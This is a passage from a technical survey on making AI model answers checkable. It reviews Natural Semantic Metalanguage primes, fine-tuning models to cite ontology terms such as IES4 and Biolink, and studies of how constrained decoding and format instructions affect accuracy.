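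Vanhatalo, Tissari and Idström (2014), in *Revisiting the Universality of Natural Semantic Metalanguage*, describe what happened when they looked for the primes in Finnish. Several had no obvious equivalent:

- "Bad" has two main candidates. *Paha* is close to "evil" and *huono* usually means low in quality. A Finn can say of an alcoholic that he is a *huono* person but not *paha*.
- "Thing" covers both objects and ideas in English. Finnish has *asia* for abstract matters and *esine* for fairly small, lifeless objects, and neither word normally applies to a house or a cat. The researchers mostly fell back on the word for "something".
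- "More" also appears in explications as part of "anymore", for which Finnish has a separate word, *enää*. The researchers count this as a second meaning, because "more" is about quantity and "anymore" is about time.
- "Live" can mean being alive or residing somewhere. Finnish has a verb for each, and the theory's own model sentences do not always make clear which it intends.

They suspect that some features of the primes really belong to English, the language in which linguists have written most explications.

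Defenders of the theory reply that a prime is one sense of a word, not the word itself. They say a set of model sentences fixes that sense, and linguists should look for whatever expresses it in each language. They also allow a language to have several forms of one prime for use in different contexts, as English has "much" and "many". When the Finnish researchers raised their objections with Goddard, he linked "more" and "anymore" through a shared sense of heading forwards, which did not persuade them. For the disputed use of "one" in "hold one in one hand", he suggested a longer wording that would avoid the problem but could be harder to understand.

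Each of these replies is plausible, but together they make the claim of universality hard to test, because a linguist can explain almost any mismatch as a second sense or an alternative form. Vanhatalo and colleagues report using the Finnish primes successfully in many explications, and they do not reject the theory.

The defenders argue more convincingly that explications in ordinary words are easier to prove wrong than formal analyses. Formal linguists have analysed "x kills y" as x causing y to die. English speakers do not use "kill" and "cause to die" in quite the same way, but some linguists responded that the formal term CAUSE does not mean the same as the English word "cause". That protects the analysis from evidence about how people speak. By contrast, Baartmans and colleagues point out that the explication of "ill" includes the phrase "not a short time", while that of "sick" does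 not. If this is right, people should use "ill" less often than "sick" for brief complaints, which anyone can check in a collection of texts.

The evidence that semantic primes are universal comes from a small sample of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. A 2018 overview listed by NSM Approach gives a figure of about thirty languages, while Baartmans and colleagues give more than 90.

Comparing English primes with their Finnish equivalents is useful even for an assistant that answers only in English, because it shows where an English prime covers two meanings. An operator who reads "the pump is bad" in an answer limited to primes can't tell whether the pump is poorly made or likely to hurt someone.

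### Whether people recognise the meaning

If explications capture what words mean, people should be able to identify a word from its explication. Vanhatalo, Tissari and colleagues (2019), in *Something bad can now happen to me here*, tested this with 130 native speakers of Finnish. They translated published explications of seven emotion words, simplified them a little, and asked people to match each one to one or more emotions from a list of 15.

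| Explication of | Chose the intended word | Most common other choice |
|---|---|---|
| Love | 93% | Happiness, 76% |
| Fear | 76% | Anxiety, 92% |
| Joy | 72% | Happiness, 67% |
| Disgust | 65% | Anxiety, 58% |
| Anger | 63% | Anxiety, 79% |
| Surprise | 52% | Contentment, 32% |
| Sadness | 51% | Anxiety, 80% |

The explications of fear, anger and sadness all made people think of anxiety more often than of the intended word. They seem to have conveyed that somebody felt bad about something, but not which bad feeling it was. People also responded very differently to separate lines of the same explication. For example, 95% connected "something bad can now happen to me here" with fear, but only 8% did so for "I want to do something".

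Some of the confusion may come from the translation. All but one of the explications were written for English words, and the Finnish word for anger also means hatred. Results were more favourable in an earlier survey, in which Gladkova and colleagues asked 101 people in 2016 to rate explications of English interjections such as "wow" and "yuck". The average rating was 5.38 out of 7. But agreeing that a description fits a word you can see is easier than working out the word from the description.

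The Finnish survey is probably closer than the DeepNSM test to the situation of someone reading a model's answer in primes, who would not have the original word to compare it with. The DeepNSM grader models had an easier task in one respect, because they were given the explication together with a passage that used the hidden word.

### Looking for primes inside language models

Other research examines whether models already represent the primes internally. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. *Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (July 2026) objects that it explains little to say a model writes sad text because its representation of sadness is active. It looks for simpler parts, using the primes as candidates.

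The study covers four models with one to nine billion parameters. The primes can be recovered from the models' internal activity. In one of the models, the researchers also pushed that activity in a direction based on primes. This changed the emotion about three times as strongly, and twice as selectively, as the best direction based on appraisals, which are judgements about an event, such as whether it is pleasant or under one's control. The model also treated an explication written in primes as interchangeable with the name of the emotion.

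The intervention is the most interesting result because it shows that the prime-based direction affects what the model does. Finding a concept in a model's activity does not show this, since the model may never use it. However, the experiment compared primes only with appraisals, and in a single model. "Good", "bad", "want" and "know" are among the most common words in English, so a model trained on English would presumably represent them whether or not the theory is true. To show that the primes are special, researchers would need to compare them with equally common words that are not primes, such as "help" or "home".

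Emotion is also a favourable subject because linguists have spent decades explicating emotion words in terms of thinking, wanting and feeling, so the results may not carry over to subjects such as valves or medicines. They also do not show whether a model writing in primes would accurately report its own internal states, which is what a supervisor would most want to know.

### From explaining words to answering questions

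DeepNSM received a word with examples of its use and had to say what the word meant. It was not asked to answer questions, which requires selecting facts, putting them in order and saying how certain they are. Baartmans and colleagues suggest that models could one day write in primes to reach speakers of every language, and that explications could make a model's reasoning more transparent, but their experiments do not test either idea.

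*Faithful by Definition* (Xing and Cambria, 2026) describes the closest experiment that goes beyond single words. Its system identifies the emotion from a short description of an event in somebody's life. A fine-tuned model first turns the description into a script in the vocabulary of Natural Semantic Metalanguage, with twelve slots for different kinds of information. The system then chooses the emotion by applying fixed rules, taken from published explications, to the script alone. For instance, a rule might return "sadness" if the script contained lines meaning that something bad had happened and that the person could do nothing about it.

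Unlike an ordinary explanation, the script must be the reason for the label, because the rules have no other information. A person can check each line of the script against the original description. The model that writes the script can still get it wrong. The system chose the correct emotion only 33% of the time, or 48% when it could decline to answer. Xing and Cambria found no significant difference from a conventional model, but their test set was small, so they could have missed one.

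Writing answers in primes would not by itself give an assistant this guarantee. Developers would also need fixed rules for deriving the answer from a script. Published explications provide such rules for emotions, but not for most questions people ask.

Length and detail would also be problems. If an explication takes 30 words, replacing five words in a sentence adds about 145. The only exact numbers among the primes are "one" and "two", so a dose of 20 milligrams would need molecules for both the number and the unit. Researchers would also have no ready way to score the result. The substitution test works because each explication has one hidden word for the grader to guess, but an answer about a dose has none. Researchers would have to ask readers what they had learned from the answer and compare their responses with those of people who had read it in ordinary English.

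The single-word results are more directly useful for writing the definitions in a controlled lexicon. A model could draft explications for a core of 2,000 general words much faster than linguists could. Baartmans and colleagues advise that people verify the drafts before any authoritative use. The example of "rough" supports this advice, since one misplaced "not" reversed the definition and a check against the word list would not have caught the error.

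## Experiments in training models to use an ontology's terms

A reasoner cannot test an answer written in semantic primes, because the primes have no axioms. It can only test statements written in an ontology's own terms. Developers have trained models to write such statements, but mostly as data for other programs rather than as answers for people. The work closest to a question-answering assistant is in chemical engineering, where researchers trained a model to end its answers with ontology citations.

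### Answers with citations

The researchers behind *Integrating Ontologies with Large Language Models for Enhanced Control Systems* started with the manual that the US Food and Drug Administration gives its inspectors. They turned it into training data in four steps:

1. A program found the subject, verb and object of each statement, such as "Inspector issues Form 482".
2. It linked subjects and objects to similar entries in COPE, an ontology of process equipment.
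3. Templates turned each statement into a question and an answer.
4. The program added the ontology label to the question, and a citation such as "[COPE: Equipment_Sterilizer]" to the end of the answer.

For the second step, the program scored how well each ontology entry o matched a phrase m:

S(o | m) = λ₁ · (shared word pairs) + λ₂ · (similarity of embeddings) + λ₃ · (shared letter sequences)

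Embeddings are lists of numbers that place words with related meanings close together. The three weights add up to 1. The program made a link if the score reached a set threshold. The researchers acknowledge that the system still relies on similar wording, so it may not recognise "clean enclosure" as another name for a "sterile sample chamber".

They then fine-tuned two copies of T5-base, a small and fairly old Google model, one with the ontology labels and citations and one on plain text. The test set had 36,817 examples. To score an answer, they compared E, the set of ontology terms in it, with E*, the set in the reference answer:

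- Ontology precision = |E ∩ E*| / |E|
- Ontology recall = |E ∩ E*| / |E*|
- Citation coverage = the share of answers with at least one valid ontology reference

If the reference includes a pump, a valve and a filter, and the model's answer includes a pump and a sensor, precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/3. The researchers also calculated a "hallucination rate", the average share of an answer's nouns that match nothing in the ontology.

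| Measure | Plain text | With ontology labels |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference | 7% | 9.5% |
| Ontology precision | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Ontology recall | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Citation coverage | 6% | 22% |
| Hallucination rate | 91% | 70% |

Every measure improved, but 78% of the trained model's answers still had no valid citation. The researchers mention the restricted decoding stage and "citation gate" in their abstract, but their methods section lists only beam search, with adjustments for length and repetition. A gate that rejected uncited answers would have raised coverage to 100%, so it cannot have been working in this test. The results are evidence about the effect of fine-tuning and don't show whether restricting output helps.

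The hallucination rate is also narrow, since it measures only whether an answer's terms match entries in COPE. If COPE has no entry for "investigator", a correct answer about investigators counts as partly hallucinated, while a false sentence made entirely of COPE terms scores zero. The manual is about inspections and COPE is about equipment, so many valid nouns probably had no match. The reference terms also came from the automatic linking, and no person appears to have checked them.

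### Writing statements in published ontologies

Tesseract Academy got much higher scores on an easier task. Its two models turn an English description into RDF or a similar format, using the terms of a published ontology, rather than answering questions. One model writes IES4, the British defence and security ontology, which has 510 classes and 204 properties. The other writes two biomedical formats: Biolink, a shared set of categories and relationships, and GO-CAM, which describes how the activities of gene products affect one another.

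The developer, known as fabsssss on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, worked backwards to get reliable training data. A program built a set of statements from valid terms, then wrote an English description of it. In *Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B*, fabsssss reports 1,589 such pairs for IES4, covering 14 kinds of scenario, including employment, ownership and communication. A language model reworded some descriptions, and the developer discarded any rewording that lost a name or a year.

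In the biology edition of *Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B*, fabsssss gives the biomedical model's results on ordinary Biolink examples and on a harder set of 90 examples that each combine several relationships, which the model never saw in training.

| Test | Outputs with only real terms, before and after training | Invented terms, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| IES4, familiar patterns | 0% → 88.6% | 93.7% → 1.0% |
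| IES4, government sample data | 0% → 30.0% | Not given |
| Biolink, familiar patterns | 0% → 100% | 41.8% → 0% |
| Biolink, several relationships | 0% → 88.9% | 25.9% → 3.8% |

The two columns use different units. Tesseract Academy's *Teaching an open-source LLM a government information standard* explains that an output conforms only if all its terms are real. If a typical output has 12 terms and errors are independent, one invented term in a hundred would produce the 88.6% figure, since 0.99¹² ≈ 0.886.

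The IES4 model was much weaker on the government's own sample data, where fine-tuning reduced the share of outputs that a program could read as valid RDF from 90% to 70%. The model did better when the prompt supplied a different ontology to follow. After training on 448 examples of this kind, it used permitted relations 91.7% of the time on new ones, compared with 75% for the base model. A general assistant would need to be able to follow an ontology supplied in the prompt, because no single ontology covers everything people ask about.

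The scores of 0% before training look suspicious because the base model got 0% even on choosing the correct identifier from a list of candidates, where guessing should sometimes succeed. It may have given some correct answers in a format that the scoring program rejected. In Tesseract Academy's *Fluency is saturated. Correctness is not*, the same base model, without fine-tuning, wrote valid Biolink for all 30 gene–disease facts in the test. The developer does not explain the difference. Fine-tuning probably helped, but the improvement from 0% to 100% may exaggerate how much the model learned about Biolink.

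That benchmark also included general models from Anthropic. Claude Opus used only real terms and the required structure in every task, including those that needed identifiers from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of 48,329 terms. The untuned Qwen model failed every task that asked it to label a biological process, because it invented plausible seven-digit identifiers. A strong model may therefore need no special training for a widely used ontology, but fine-tuning could still matter for IES4, which is much more obscure.

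These are all the developer's own results, but other people can check them. The developer has published the model weights, the training data, and the programs that generated the data and scored the output.

### Correcting invented terms

A program can also return invalid terms to the model for correction. Tesseract Academy gave its models up to three rounds of correction on the IES4 tests. The untrained model stayed at 0%, and it invented another term when told that one did not exist. The fine-tuned model improved from 95% to 100% on familiar patterns in this test, and from 30% to 50% on the government data.

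With ten times as much training data, conformance on the government data was still 30%. The developer found that the failures were mostly invented terms close to real ones, such as `hasParticipant` for `isParticipantIn`. A later version of the model scored 27% on its own, 45% when the checking program only reported which terms were invalid, and 82% when the program also suggested the nearest real term. The test used only tens of prompts, so these figures are approximate.

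Suggesting the nearest term can reverse a relationship, and the conformance score cannot detect this because every term is real. Suppose the model writes that a briefing `hasParticipant` Priya, then accepts the suggestion `isParticipantIn` without changing the order. The statement now means that the briefing took part in Priya. A rule about which classes a relation may connect could catch this mistake, because a briefing is not a person. It would not catch a reversal between two people, such as who employs whom.

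Masking would prevent invented terms by allowing the model to write only IES4's 714 classes and properties. The published tests correct terms only after the model has written them. A mask could have the same weakness as the suggestions, because a model that would otherwise write `hasParticipant` would have to use another term from the list.

### Refusing what the ontology cannot express

Some content cannot be expressed in an ontology. IES4 can record that Priya Patel worked for a bank and attended a briefing, but the developer says it cannot express opinions, speculation or causal claims. Given the sentence "Priya probably left the bank because of the briefing", a model should decline to encode it or point out what is missing. If the model records only that she left and that she attended the briefing, it drops "probably" and "because", but the checks will still pass, since all the remaining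 terms exist in the ontology.

The IES4 training data includes a set of 210 examples that covers the definitions of terms and teaches the model to refuse such requests. fabsssss does not report how often the trained model refuses when it should. It acknowledges that the biomedical model rarely refuses malformed requests. The program that checks the biomedical model's output does not detect what the model left out.

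An earlier experiment took a similar approach with a tiny ontology of family relationships. In *Ontology-Guided On-Device Conversational Knowledge Capture with Large Language Models* (2024), Çöplü, Bendiken and colleagues trained a model to record facts that users mentioned about their relatives. Of the 177 training prompts, 32 had nothing to do with family and were used to train the model to record nothing in such cases. The researchers do not give a separate score for this behaviour.

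Their other results suggest that a few examples of refusal may not be enough. A model trained on statements about brothers did badly on statements about sisters, even though it had already learned both words. Training on both fixed the problem. If refusals generalise just as poorly, a model that has learned to refuse opinions might still encode speculation. Developers would need to test each kind of inexpressible content and count how often the model refuses something the ontology can express.

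### Real terms in false statements

The conformance tests do not measure whether a statement is true. BRCA1 is a real gene and scurvy is a real disease, so a model that writes "BRCA1 is associated with scurvy" in correct Biolink scores 100%, although scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. Tesseract Academy points out that the statements in its biomedical training data are synthetic. They follow Biolink's rules, but nobody selected them for being true. Such data is a reasonable way to teach a format to a model that only encodes what users give it, whereas an assistant also has to produce the facts.

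A model can produce an identifier that exists in the ontology but refers to the wrong term. Tesseract Academy notes that GO:0006915 is the Gene Ontology identifier for apoptosis, a form of cell death. If a model changes one digit, the result may be the identifier of another process, which would pass a check that the identifier exists. People are unlikely to notice the mistake unless the system displays the term's name beside the identifier.

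Biolink's rules specify which categories each relationship can connect, so a program can also reject a statement that puts a disease where a gene belongs. On the harder Biolink examples, 84.6% of the fine-tuned model's outputs followed these rules. The claim about scurvy also follows them because it connects a gene to a disease.

### Ontologies that describe the conversation

Gendron and colleagues use an ontology differently, to define what kind of reply a chatbot should give. In *Towards Ontology-Based Descriptions of Conversations with Qualitatively-Defined Concepts*, their first paper on the method, Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin (2025) set out to define the six European levels of language proficiency exactly. They measured 44 features of news texts that experts had graded, and trained a decision tree to predict each text's level from those features. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no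 questions about numbers, so they could convert its branches into ontology rules.

The final tree uses six features: three readability formulas, average word length, vocabulary variety and pronoun frequency. It predicts the level experts assigned 66% of the time, and most of its errors are off by one level. Language levels are also hard for people to judge. On a separate collection of sentences, human graders agreed with one another only 41% of the time.

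Gendron and colleagues then fine-tuned seven small models on text marked with these levels. When asked for a particular level, the models produced it 19% to 26% of the time, compared with 14% to 19% before training. Random guessing among six levels would be right about 17% of the time. The models' typical error fell from between 1.65 and 2.42 levels to between 1.22 and 1.77. In one published conversation, a model asked to explain machine learning at A1 replied that it was "a subset of artificial intelligence". The ontology's rules classified the reply as C2, the most advanced level.

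Reinforcement learning worked somewhat better for the job-interview chatbot. Accuracy on language level rose from 18% to 29% for Llama 3.1, but only from 18% to 21% for Qwen2.5. Both models also became better at producing a positive, neutral or negative tone on request. Gendron and colleagues then had three people hold practice interviews with the Llama version. It moved reliably through the phases of the interview, such as small talk and technical questions. Two of the three thought its tone matched the instructions more often after training, but two thought it had become worse at controlling how emotional its replies were.

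Even perfect scores here would not guarantee a closed vocabulary, because the rules depend on averages and totals. Almost any word can appear if the rest of the text compensates for it. "Theobromine" could occur in a reply that counts as A1 if the other words and the sentences were short enough. A program therefore cannot check these replies word by word, although it can do so with the graded lists for Chinese schoolchildren.

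### Controlled English or formal notation

The full proposal requires answers that people can read and programs can translate. A developer could have the model write controlled English, or have it write formal notation that a program then turns into English. Two older studies compared how reliably models write each kind of output, but they tested turning people's questions into database queries, not answering in a restricted language.

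In the earlier study, Shin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers*, used questions such as which meetings Alice would attend on 2 January. The controlled English version was "meeting whose date is jan 2 and whose attendee is alice". The formal version was a long expression with nested brackets. Models had 200 examples to learn from in each of eight subjects. GPT-3 received the most relevant ones in its prompt, while a smaller model called BART trained on them. The researchers also tried both with and without a mask that blocked invalid output. These are the shares of questions for which the query found the right answer, averaged across the eight subjects:

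| Output | GPT-3 | BART |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled English, masked | 77% | 76% |
| Formal notation, masked | 66% | 75% |
| Controlled English, unmasked | 63% | 72% |
| Formal notation, unmasked | 51% | 72% |

GPT-3 did clearly better in controlled English than in formal notation. For BART the difference was small, and formal notation was slightly better in two subjects. Fine-tuning may therefore remove most of controlled English's advantage, since it gives the model practice in the notation. Masking helped in every comparison, but the masked models also considered several candidate outputs at each step, which could explain part of the gain.

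In *Language Models as Controlled Natural Language Semantic Parsers* (2023), Lehmann, Gattogi and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 400 questions about Wikidata, a public knowledge graph with over 100 million entities, and tested them on 150 more. The largest, a version of GPT-3, answered 36% correctly when it wrote queries in SQUALL, a controlled English, and 18% in SPARQL, the standard query language. All eight models did better in SQUALL than in SPARQL. GPT-3 scored only about 20% with Sparklis, a wordier controlled language, so resembling English is not enough by itself to produce a large gain.

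Lehmann and colleagues also sorted GPT-3's mistakes in SQUALL by cause. Of 91 failures, 51 involved a missing or wrong entity or relation. Another 17 were queries that a program could not parse, which a mask could have prevented. A further 12 were well formed but meant something different from the question. For instance, when asked which basketball player had become a senator, the model wrote a query that left out basketball. Choosing the right term was therefore a bigger problem than following the grammar, as it was for the IES4 model on unfamiliar scenarios.

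The models in these studies are now very old. Claude Opus's perfect score on the Biolink and Gene Ontology tasks suggests that strong models can write some formal notations reliably without training. That benchmark did not include controlled English, but reliability is probably a weaker reason to prefer controlled English than it was in 2021. The better reason is that a supervisor can read the model's output without depending on another program to translate it.

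### How far a program could check the answers

A trained model with a checking program can produce statements whose terms nearly all exist in the ontology, at least for familiar kinds of content, so a reasoner can process them directly. This part of the proposal has the strongest results in these experiments.

Most of the tests, however, gave the model the content in advance. A person who doubts an IES4 statement about Priya can compare it with the description the model received, but someone who asks an assistant whether a pump is safe has no such description. None of these experiments measured how many of an assistant's wrong answers the checks reject, or how many correct answers they reject by mistake. Researchers would need both counts to find out how much the checks help.

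## Experiments on whether restricted output lowers accuracy

Restricted answers are easier for a program to check, but that is little use if the restriction makes the model wrong more often. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether accuracy falls when they restrict the layout of answers, for example to JSON, or the set of valid answers. They have not tested restrictions on everyday vocabulary.

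Some of these findings should apply to a controlled lexicon, because the masking works the same way and the model again has to solve a problem while following a rule. The effect sizes will probably differ. A small lexicon also blocks words the model needs for the content of its answer, which could make the drop in accuracy larger, while fine-tuning on the lexicon could make it smaller.

### How the dispute began

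*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had five models answer the same problems in free text and in formats such as JSON, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. It also tested JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON, presumably by masking. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76.6% right in free text, 49.3% when told to use JSON and 29.9% in JSON mode.

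Nearly all of GPT-3.5's JSON was valid, so unreadable output can't explain its drop to 49.3%. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, and unreadable output may explain more of that drop, since 60% of its JSON outputs had errors. When Tam and colleagues asked for JSON without specifying the fields, Claude scored 87.0%.

Part of the accuracy loss in JSON mode came from the model answering before it reasoned. In one task, which required joining the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 always filled in the answer field before the reasoning field. It got 1.8% right, compared with 56.7% in free text.

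JSON mode sometimes helped when the model had to choose from a list. Gemini 1.5 Flash picked the right diagnosis from 49 diseases 41.6% of the time in free text and 84.9% of the time in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the restriction narrowed the possible answers. However, JSON mode as they describe it guarantees only valid JSON, so the model could still name a disease that was not on the list.

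### Separating the instruction from the mask

A model in JSON mode has an instruction to use JSON and a mask that enforces it, and either could lower accuracy. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated their effects by testing models in free text, with the instruction alone, and with the same instruction plus a mask. They tested ten models on four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX) and four tasks (competition maths, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing). For the first three tasks, a correct answer counted even if the model broke the format.

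Across the six open models, the instruction alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, reasoning task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it with the instruction alone. Masking raised the share of outputs in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%, but did not make the answers more accurate.

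Masking may lower accuracy by more than the overall figure of 1.6 points, at least for some models and formats. On the maths problems in JSON, the six models lost an average of about 6.6 points without a mask and 11 with one. SmolLM3, the smallest model, lost 11.9 points without a mask and 22.8 with one.

The formatting instruction may lower accuracy partly by shortening the model's working. In 71% of comparisons, the formatted output was shorter than the free one, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Correct answers most often became wrong when the length changed a lot in either direction. This is only a correlation, and some answers would have changed by chance because the models sampled tokens at random. The correlation is still relevant to a lexicon that makes a model use several words in place of one.

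The closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, gave mixed results. GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points from the instruction alone. Three newer models (GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points on average when nothing was masked. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether this is due to training on formatted output, other training or the size of the models, but it shows that the loss is avoidable.

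With a mask, GPT-5.4 nano still did well in JSON but lost 59.4 points on maths in XML. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers. The researchers think its training for formatted output had focused on JSON. If so, a model that does well in JSON might still do badly under a word list it has never trained on.

Writing quality also fell when five models had to write in LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents, with no mask enforcing the format. Another model rated the results 4.8 to 15.7 points lower out of 100 than free text. To check whether the LaTeX commands themselves had lowered the ratings, the researchers removed them and had the remaining prose rated again, but the losses were similar. Studies of word lists have also reported some loss of fluency, although few of them compared restricted and unrestricted writing as directly.

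*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison but reached the opposite conclusion about the cause. On competition maths, asking six models for JSON lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and adding a mask lowered it by another 9.4 to 27.6 points. These models were mostly older than those in *The Format Tax* and may have had less training in writing JSON. The two studies also used different templates, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

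### Ruling out invalid answers

Nguyen and colleagues compared masked and unmasked output under the same prompt. They used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and separated three kinds of constraint:

- A format constraint fixes the layout and allows any text as the answer.
- A validity constraint also excludes answers that cannot be right, such as a word when the question asks for a number.
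- A reasoning constraint controls how the model works through the problem.

In the last-letter task, the models reasoned freely and then gave the answer in JSON. A format constraint changed accuracy by no more than 1.2 points for nine of the ten models tested and raised it by 12.9 points for the tenth. A validity constraint, which required exactly four letters because each question had four names, added between 1.0 and 17.4 points.

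In one published example, a model correctly listed the last letters of "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca" as o, y, a and a, but then gave its answer as "oya". With the mask, it had to write a fourth letter and answered "oyaa". The mask could correct this slip because the model had already worked out the right letters.

An ontology could supply similar constraints. If an operator asks which valve feeds a pump, a mask could permit only the valve names listed in the ontology. This would prevent the model from naming a sensor by mistake. But if the ontology did not include the right valve, the model would have to name a wrong one.

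In *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) added small errors to multiple-choice questions, such as an extra space after "Answer:". On one test of everyday knowledge, this reduced a small Gemma model's score from 43.0% to zero. Zero is worse than guessing, so the model had presumably stopped answering in a form that the scoring program recognised. Restricting the output to the option labels, and listing those labels in the prompt, brought the score back above 40%. The researchers warn, however, that their method can lower accuracy if the permitted tokens do not match the correct answer.

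Reasoning constraints had less consistent effects. Nguyen and colleagues made models begin their answers with "Let's think step by step". This raised one small model's score on school maths from 75.8% to 77.7%, but another model's score on competition problems fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. The competition scores varied by several points between runs, so some of that drop may be due to chance.

### A small test with substitute words

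Among these studies, a small test by Nguyen and colleagues came closest to restricting vocabulary. They had four models classify film reviews. The prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative", but in one condition a mask blocked both words and allowed ten others, including "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Critical".

| Model | No mask | Substitutes only | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.6% | 76.0% | 5.6 |
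| Qwen3-4B | 92.6% | 83.4% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 89.6% | 80.8% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.6% | 85.8% | 8.8 |

With a mask that permitted only the two usual labels, three models scored the same as without it, and the fourth scored 0.2 points higher. Substitute labels made all four less accurate, and the best model's error rate rose from 5.4% to 14.2%.

Nguyen and colleagues see the results as promising for filters that block prohibited words, since the models usually still conveyed the right judgement. The results are less encouraging for a system that people rely on for facts, because the models made many more mistakes even on an easy task with two possible answers and five substitutes for each.

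However, the test may exaggerate the problem. The prompt instructed the models to use exactly the words that the mask blocked, and did not list the allowed substitutes. A model trained on the substitutes might lose much less accuracy. "Critical" is also a poor substitute for "Negative", because it can mean "essential".

### Wrong answers in valid form

A mask can also make errors harder to notice. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on simple arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Masking raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 61.5% to 100%. The share with the right answer fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and the share that were correctly formatted but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

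Many of the correct answers produced without a mask were in a form that other software couldn't use. When only answers that were both correct and usable were counted, the scores were 12.0% without a mask and 11.0% with one, so the mask made little difference. But it replaced many outputs that a program would have rejected with wrong answers that a program would accept.

Ray then asked one of the models to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. All its outputs were correctly formatted with and without a mask, but 91.5% had the right details without the mask and 48.0% with it. Nearly all the masked errors were wrong durations. For instance, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo produced an entry for 180 minutes. A calendar would accept this entry, as the reasoner accepted the false answer "V12 is open".

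This result is puzzling because Nguyen and colleagues' proof implies that a mask cannot make a permitted correct answer less likely if the prompt stays the same. The unmasked outputs were also all valid, so the mask should have had almost nothing to block. One possible explanation is that the mask was stricter than the validity check. A check usually ignores spacing and field order, whereas a mask may allow only one version and so block the exact text the model would otherwise have written. In that case, the mask's setup caused the loss of accuracy, and a better setup might avoid it.

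The effect also varied by model. SmolLM2 became more accurate with a mask because it was very poor at writing JSON without one. Its score changed when Ray ran it with different software, so developers would need to test a mask on the system they intend to use.

### Why the studies disagree

These studies appear to contradict each other partly because they count correct answers differently. All the comparisons below are between masked and unmasked output.

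| Study and test | What counts | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, six open models | Right answer in any form | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Reddy and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Right answer in any form | 71.2% | 43.6% |
| Ray, three small models | Right answer in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Ray, the same outputs | Right answer in the required form | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B, maths in JSON | Right answer in the required form | 0% | 86.7% |

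Almost none of Gemma's unmasked outputs met the format rules, which reject even correct JSON if it is inside the markers that models often put around code. Its increase from 0% to 86.7% with masking therefore does not show that masking improved its maths. Better instructions can sometimes solve this formatting problem without a mask. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), which required answers in a set format, GPT-4o scored 0% on school maths with a plain prompt and 95.2% with an improved one.

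Both ways of counting matter for the full proposal, because a program needs answers in the required form but a person could understand a right answer without it.

Even when the studies count answers in the same way, they disagree about whether the instruction or the mask does more harm. Lee et al. and Nguyen et al. mainly blame the instruction, while Reddy et al. blame the mask. There is better evidence that models lose the most accuracy when they are small, unfamiliar with the format or unable to work through the problem before answering. A controlled lexicon would be unfamiliar to any model that had not trained on it.

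### Reasoning first and restricting later

Most of these researchers recommend the same remedy, which Ray calls "reason free, constrain late". The model works through the problem in ordinary language, and the restriction applies only when it gives the final answer. It can do this in several ways:

- The model writes a complete answer, and then the same model or another one converts it in a separate step.
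- The model reasons in ordinary text and a mask switches on when it reaches the final answer.
- A model trained to think before answering does so in a separate section that the user may not see.

Lee and colleagues found that converting answers to the required format in a separate step, instead of producing formatted output in a single step, significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. Thinking first improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and lowered it in 11. For writing in LaTeX, conversion reduced the accuracy loss to between 0.5 and 7.0 points, but thinking first did not reliably help.

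Reddy and colleagues explain the benefit of a draft using Z, the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens. If the draft already contains the answer, the model is more likely to continue in the required format, so Z is higher and the mask distorts the output less. For their largest model, accuracy on competition maths was 47.6% with a mask alone and 58.6% with a draft first. The drafts were right 76.0% of the time, so converting them to the required format still lowered accuracy by 17.4 percentage points.

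Adding a draft need not take much longer. Reddy and colleagues ran 500 problems on one model in 1.57 minutes with a mask alone and 1.78 minutes with a mask and a draft. The mask accounted for most of that time, since free text took only 0.15 minutes. *When Correct Isn't Usable* also found that masking took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as a plain prompt on school maths, but it was not slow on a harder set of problems.

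### What a supervisor can no longer check

This remedy takes the reasoning out of the controlled vocabulary, so the word-list check and the reasoner would apply only to the final statement.

Restricting the answer may have little effect on the thinking that precedes it. In *The Format Tax*, at most about 3% of sentences in the models' thinking mentioned anything to do with the format, and the amount of thinking depended mainly on the question. This is probably why thinking protected accuracy so well, and it suggests that a model limited to a controlled vocabulary in its answers would still reason in ordinary language.

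The conversion can also change the answer. Reddy and colleagues found that between 72.9% and 83.6% of correct drafts from four models were still correct after conversion. The conversion turned a wrong draft into a right answer at most 3.3% of the time, so it did not work as a check on the reasoning.

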